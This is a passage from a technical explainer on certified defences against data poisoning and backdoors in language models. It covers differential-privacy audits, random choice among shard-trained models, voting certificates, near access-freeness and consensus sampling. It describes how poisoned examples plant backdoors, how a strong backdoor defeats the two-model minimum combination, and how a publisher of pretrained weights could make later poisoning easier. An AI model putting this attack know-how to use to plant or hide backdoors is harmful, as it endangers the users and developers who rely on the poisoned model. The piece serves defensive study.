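| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| No finite ε (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.79 |

When every run started from the same weights, the measured values were between about a quarter and a seventh of the proved ones. Random starting weights made the poison harder to detect, and tighter clipping usually did too. The standard proofs don't account for either effect. All of these models had a training accuracy between 96% and 98%, so a developer could not have told from accuracy how vulnerable they were.

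A gap of this size matters much more for a group of examples than for one. At the proved ε of 4, ten poisoned examples could multiply a probability by exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷. If the true ε were 0.89, the factor would be about 7,300. But the measurement shows only that the true ε is at least 0.89, so a developer who put that value into the bound would get a cap that a better attack could exceed.

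Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) introduced a better attack in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so they chose the worst ones they could construct. For models with a proved ε of 10 and 1,000 training examples, they measured an ε of at least 7.21 on handwritten digits and 6.95 on small photographs. On the full datasets, the values were 6.48 and 4.96. When one example changes, an ε of 7.21 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 1,350, compared with 22,000 for an ε of 10.

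The proved ε is therefore not very loose in the worst case, and a better proof alone is unlikely to reduce it much for DP-SGD in general. A poisoner who can only post documents online does not choose the starting weights, but someone who publishes a pretrained model for others to fine-tune could in principle choose weights that make later poisoning more effective.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes later auditing methods that need only one or two training runs, which makes them more practical for large models. It also cites evidence that models with the same proved ε can leak very different amounts of information depending on their training settings.

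The same formula gives a rough audit of the film-review classifier. If the success rate with six poisoned sentences is taken as the starting probability, the attack with 673 sentences implies an ε of at least about 0.005, 1/200 of the proved value of 1. Five training runs are too few for a reliable lower bound, and the attacker was not trying to measure ε. The 2020 audits used at most eight poisoned examples, so they do not show how much of this gap would remain if an attacker designed hundreds of sentences to get past clipping and noise.

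## Other ways to bound what poisoning can do to generated text

The cap from differential privacy grows exponentially with k. Developers can get limits that grow differently by splitting the training data among many models, or by comparing a model with one they trust. These methods do not need noise in training, but they have other drawbacks.

### Choosing one of many models at random

Suppose a developer divides the training data into N parts, trains one model on each part, and picks one of the N models at random to answer a prompt. If each poisoned example lands in a single part, k examples can affect at most k models. Let pᵢ be the probability that model i shows the behaviour after clean training, and pᵢ′ the same probability after poisoned training. The overall probability is the average over the models, so

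pₖ − p₀ = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ).

The difference is zero for every model whose part did not change and at most 1 for the others. At most k terms remain, which gives

pₖ ≤ p₀ + k/N.

Each further example adds at most 1/N to the cap instead of multiplying it by exp(ε). Theorem 5.1 of *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* is a more general result that also allows for noise in the model's input. Choosing a model at random is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. This is a very poor privacy guarantee, because a model could output the records in its part word for word, but it can still be a useful limit on poisoning.

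The developer must assign each example to a part without regard to the other examples, for instance by using a hash, a number calculated from the document's text. If the developer instead cut a list of documents into blocks of 100, inserting one document would shift every document after it and could change all the later blocks. Even with a hash, editing a page may move it to a different part, so the edit can affect two models and counts as two changes.

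The next table compares this cap for N = 500 with the cap from pure differential privacy. The behaviour starts at a probability of one in a million.

| Poisoned examples (k) | Random choice among 500 models | Pure privacy, ε = 0.1 | Pure privacy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.00016% | 0.015% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.015% | no useful limit |
| 250 | 50% | no useful limit | no useful limit |

At ε = 0.1, differential privacy gives a lower cap than random choice for up to 124 poisoned examples, after which random choice gives the lower cap. At ε = 1, random choice already gives the lower cap at 10 examples.

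Random choice protects least well against rare behaviours. Even if no clean model shows a behaviour, five poisoned examples can raise its probability to 1%. To keep that probability below 0.1% with 250 poisoned examples, the developer would need to split the data into more than 250,000 parts, and a model trained on such a small share would learn very little.

An attacker can also try again. If the developer picks a new model for every answer, five poisoned examples give the attacker up to a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Picking one model permanently would prevent this, but the other 499 models would go unused, which is equivalent to training on a random 500th of the data.

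The bound assumes that a single example can take complete control of a model, which is pessimistic. The fine-tuning attack by Souly and colleagues needed about 20 examples to work half the time. If every model in the collection needed 20, 250 examples could control at most 12 of the 500 models, or 2.4% of the answers instead of 50%. But a developer cannot rely on the 2.4% figure, since a better attack might need fewer examples per model.

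### Letting the models vote

Ghitu and Wicker also train one model on each part, but all their models vote on every token. They call an answer stable if an attacker with k examples cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker cannot turn it into a harmful output that the developer has specified in advance. Suppose the specified harmful output for a cleaning assistant is advice to mix bleach with ammonia. If poisoning can make the assistant start its answer with "To" instead of "You", the answer is not stable, but it is still valid as long as the attacker cannot make the assistant give that advice.

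In the earlier example, with 60 votes for the winning token and 35 for the runner-up, the token is stable against 12 poisoned examples. Suppose another five models vote for a harmful token. If each poisoned example moves one vote, an attacker needs 29 of them to make the harmful token win. The attacker has to take 27 votes from the winner and two from the runner-up, which leaves them with 33 each and gives the harmful token 34. The token is therefore valid against 28 poisoned examples.

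In Ghitu and Wicker's largest test, an AI agent had to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. They counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to cause such a call. This is close to the maximum possible with 500 models, because even if they all agree, changing 250 votes produces a tie.

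The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning.

Choosing one of the same 500 models at random could let 248 poisoned examples determine 49.6% of the answers. If the models vote instead, those examples cannot change the tool call for the median request, but a few more might change it every time. Voting also completely removes rare behaviours below this threshold. For example, if two of the 500 models have a backdoor and the rest agree on a refusal, the harmful answer never appears.

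A probability cap resembles validity more than stability, because it limits a chosen set of outputs and lets the rest of the text change. However, the cap can cover a category as broad as "all compliant answers", while Ghitu and Wicker's method checks particular harmful tokens or phrases. With their method, though, the developer does not need to estimate p₀, because the votes on the prompt determine the certificate.

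Voting is slow. On one graphics processor, the tool-choosing agent took 150 seconds to respond instead of 0.3, because 500 models had to run one after another. Running them in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would take far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made responses about six times as fast, but it lowered the median number of poisoned examples needed to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

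The guarantees are also much weaker for open-ended text, because changing one token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker split a human preference dataset into 20 parts and used it to train models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the average number of tokens they could certify from the start of an answer.

| Poisoned examples | Stable tokens | Valid tokens |
|---|---|---|
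| 1 | 5.8 to 6.3 | 20 to 25 |
| 9 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 8 to 9 |

The two tests used slightly different sampling settings, so the columns are only roughly comparable. For validity, the researchers assumed the model had already begun the harmful text and asked whether poisoning could make it continue.

As with private training, the protection in practice exceeded the guarantee. The researchers also poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a certificate for 20 models could cover. In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model but only 5.7% when 20 models voted.

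### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, take a different approach, which they call near access-freeness. They wanted to stop models from copying protected works. For each work, they assume that there is a safe model trained without it. Another model is near access-free with a budget of b bits if, for every prompt x and text y,

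p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵇ · safe(y | x).

The same factor applies to any set of texts. If the safe model shows a behaviour once in a million answers and b = 3, the other model shows it at most eight times in a million. If the safe model has no chance of showing a behaviour, neither does the other model.

This bound does not depend on the number of poisoned examples, so an attacker could poison a million documents without raising it, provided that none of them influenced the safe model. But the bound is useful only if the safe model also rarely shows the behaviour on the triggered prompt, and a model free of poison can still comply with harmful requests.

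Vyas and colleagues suggest training the safe model on a small, carefully checked dataset, or only on data from before the protected work existed. Against poisoning, the second option would mean using data from before the attacker started posting, but the developer may not know when that was.

They also describe a method that does not require a checked dataset. The developer splits the data in half and trains two models, q₁ and q₂. The combined model gives each text the smaller of its two probabilities, divided by a number Z that makes the total equal to 1:

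p(y | x) = min( q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) ) / Z.

The combined probability is at most 1/Z times the probability under either model, where Z measures how much the models overlap. Z is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same text. If a protected work appears in only one half of the training data, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work.

This can work well against a moderately successful backdoor. Suppose the clean model complies with a triggered request one time in a million, and the poisoned model complies half the time. If both models word their refusals the same way, Z is about 0.5, and the combined model complies at most about two times in a million.

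But a stronger backdoor defeats it. Suppose the poisoned model always responds with one harmful text, to which the clean model gives a probability of one in a million. The smaller probability is then one in a million for this text and zero for every other text, so Z is also one in a million. Dividing by Z gives the harmful text a probability of 100%. The inequality still holds, but its factor of 1/Z is now a million, so it no longer limits the harmful text's probability.

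An attacker can also put poison in both halves. For a work that appears in m examples, Vyas and colleagues use m + 1 parts, so at least one part does not contain it. By the same argument, 250 poisoned examples would require 251 parts. The combined model would then use the smallest of 251 probabilities for each text, so Z could be tiny even without an attack.

### Budgets for copyright and for backdoors

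A bound that prevents copying may be far too loose to stop a backdoor. When Vyas and colleagues combined two models with 350 million parameters, the bound averaged 0.228 bits per token. At that rate, the bound for a 500-token answer would be 114 bits, or a factor of about 2 × 10³⁴ in probability.

This bound can still protect a copyrighted passage. At the models' average of about 3.2 bits of uncertainty per token, an exact 500-token text has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰, which remains negligible when multiplied by 2¹¹⁴. A backdoor usually targets a much more probable category of text, such as all compliant answers. If that category starts at a probability of one in a million, the bound allows it to rise as high as 1 for answers of 88 tokens or more. The factor exp(kε), by contrast, does not depend on the length of the answer.

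He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) apply near access-freeness to larger models in *Anchored Decoding*. They trained a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters on openly licensed text and used it to restrain Llama 3.1 70B. For each token, the method sets probabilities as close as possible to the larger model's without exceeding the remaining budget for departing from the safe model's. When the two models' probabilities are similar, more of the budget is left for later tokens.

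The combination was only about 1.1 times slower than the larger model alone. At settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, web searches supported 53% of the combination's claims in short biographies, compared with 9% of the safe model's. A safe model can therefore be much weaker than the model it restrains.

The main version of this method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Some texts can exceed the average, so He and colleagues also offer a version that limits the ratio for every text. They suggest using the method for safety restrictions as well as copyright, but this would need smaller budgets than they tested. Their smallest was 0.1 per token for up to 200 tokens, or 20 in total. Keeping a one-in-a-million behaviour below 50% requires a total below about 6.2, using natural logarithms.

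*CleanGen* (2024) uses a similar comparison to defend against backdoors. If a possibly backdoored model gives a token a much higher probability than a reference model does, the method replaces the token with the reference model's choice. The reference model may be compromised too, because a provably clean one is hard to obtain. But without a trusted model, the method can't provide the kind of cap that near access-freeness does.

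Near access-freeness also limits only one answer at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still let a user copy training data word for word, by sending a fixed series of prompts that each reveal a few more bits. With differentially private training, a single factor of exp(kε) applies to the whole series of answers. Cohen also proves that differential privacy protects against copying if the developer first removes repeated copyrighted material. Repetition weakens the protection for the same reason that a larger k weakens the bound on poisoning.

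### Declining to answer when models disagree

The strong backdoor in the two-model example succeeded because the combined model had to give an answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) lets the system abstain instead. The method uses n models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but the developer does not need to know which ones. Each round has three steps.

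1. Pick a model at random and sample an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability of that answer under all n models.
3. Return the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all n.

If the system has not returned an answer after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe and the third is poisoned. The poisoned model always generates a particular harmful text, and each safe model generates it with probability one in a million. The system samples this text in about a third of the rounds. It accepts the text with probability equal to the average of the two smallest probabilities (one in a million) divided by the average of all three (about one third), which is about three in a million. The chance of returning the text in any one round is therefore one in a million, the same as for a safe model.

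The chance of returning a text in a given round is the average of its s smallest probabilities under the n models, which cannot be higher than its average probability under s safe models. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. The other n − s models cannot raise this limit, however they behave, and a text that the safe models never produce remains impossible.

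More rounds make abstention less likely but raise the limit on how often the system can give harmful answers. Kalai and colleagues show that if the two safe models overlap by at least 20%, the three-model system with R rounds abstains with a probability of at most 0.9ᴿ. With 50 rounds, this is about 0.5%. If the safe models give harmful answers one time in a million, the system with 50 rounds does so at most one time in 20,000.

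The researchers tested the method on images, with one of three sources hiding a credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, which is the k/N limit for one compromised source out of three. In 30 trials with each setting, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four. The compromised source was deliberately simple, so the experiment checks that the method works as expected but doesn't test it against a capable attacker.

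To get around consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s of the models. One set of poisoned documents could reach models from different companies, because many developers collect the same web pages. Training the models on separate parts of one dataset limits each document to one model. In the worst case, the attacker then needs one poisoned example per backdoored model, or more than n − s in total. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to help less against jailbreaks, because some jailbreak prompts work on many models without any poisoning.

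Long answers are again a problem, because even two good models rarely give high probability to the same long text. Suppose two models share 90% of their probability at each token, and each puts the remaining 10% on tokens to which the other gives zero probability. For a text of 100 tokens, their overlap is about 0.003%, so the system would almost always abstain. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

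*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. After the last round, the software abstains with probability 1/2 and otherwise chooses among the rejected answers with the highest acceptance scores. The user may therefore get an answer that the original method would have withheld.
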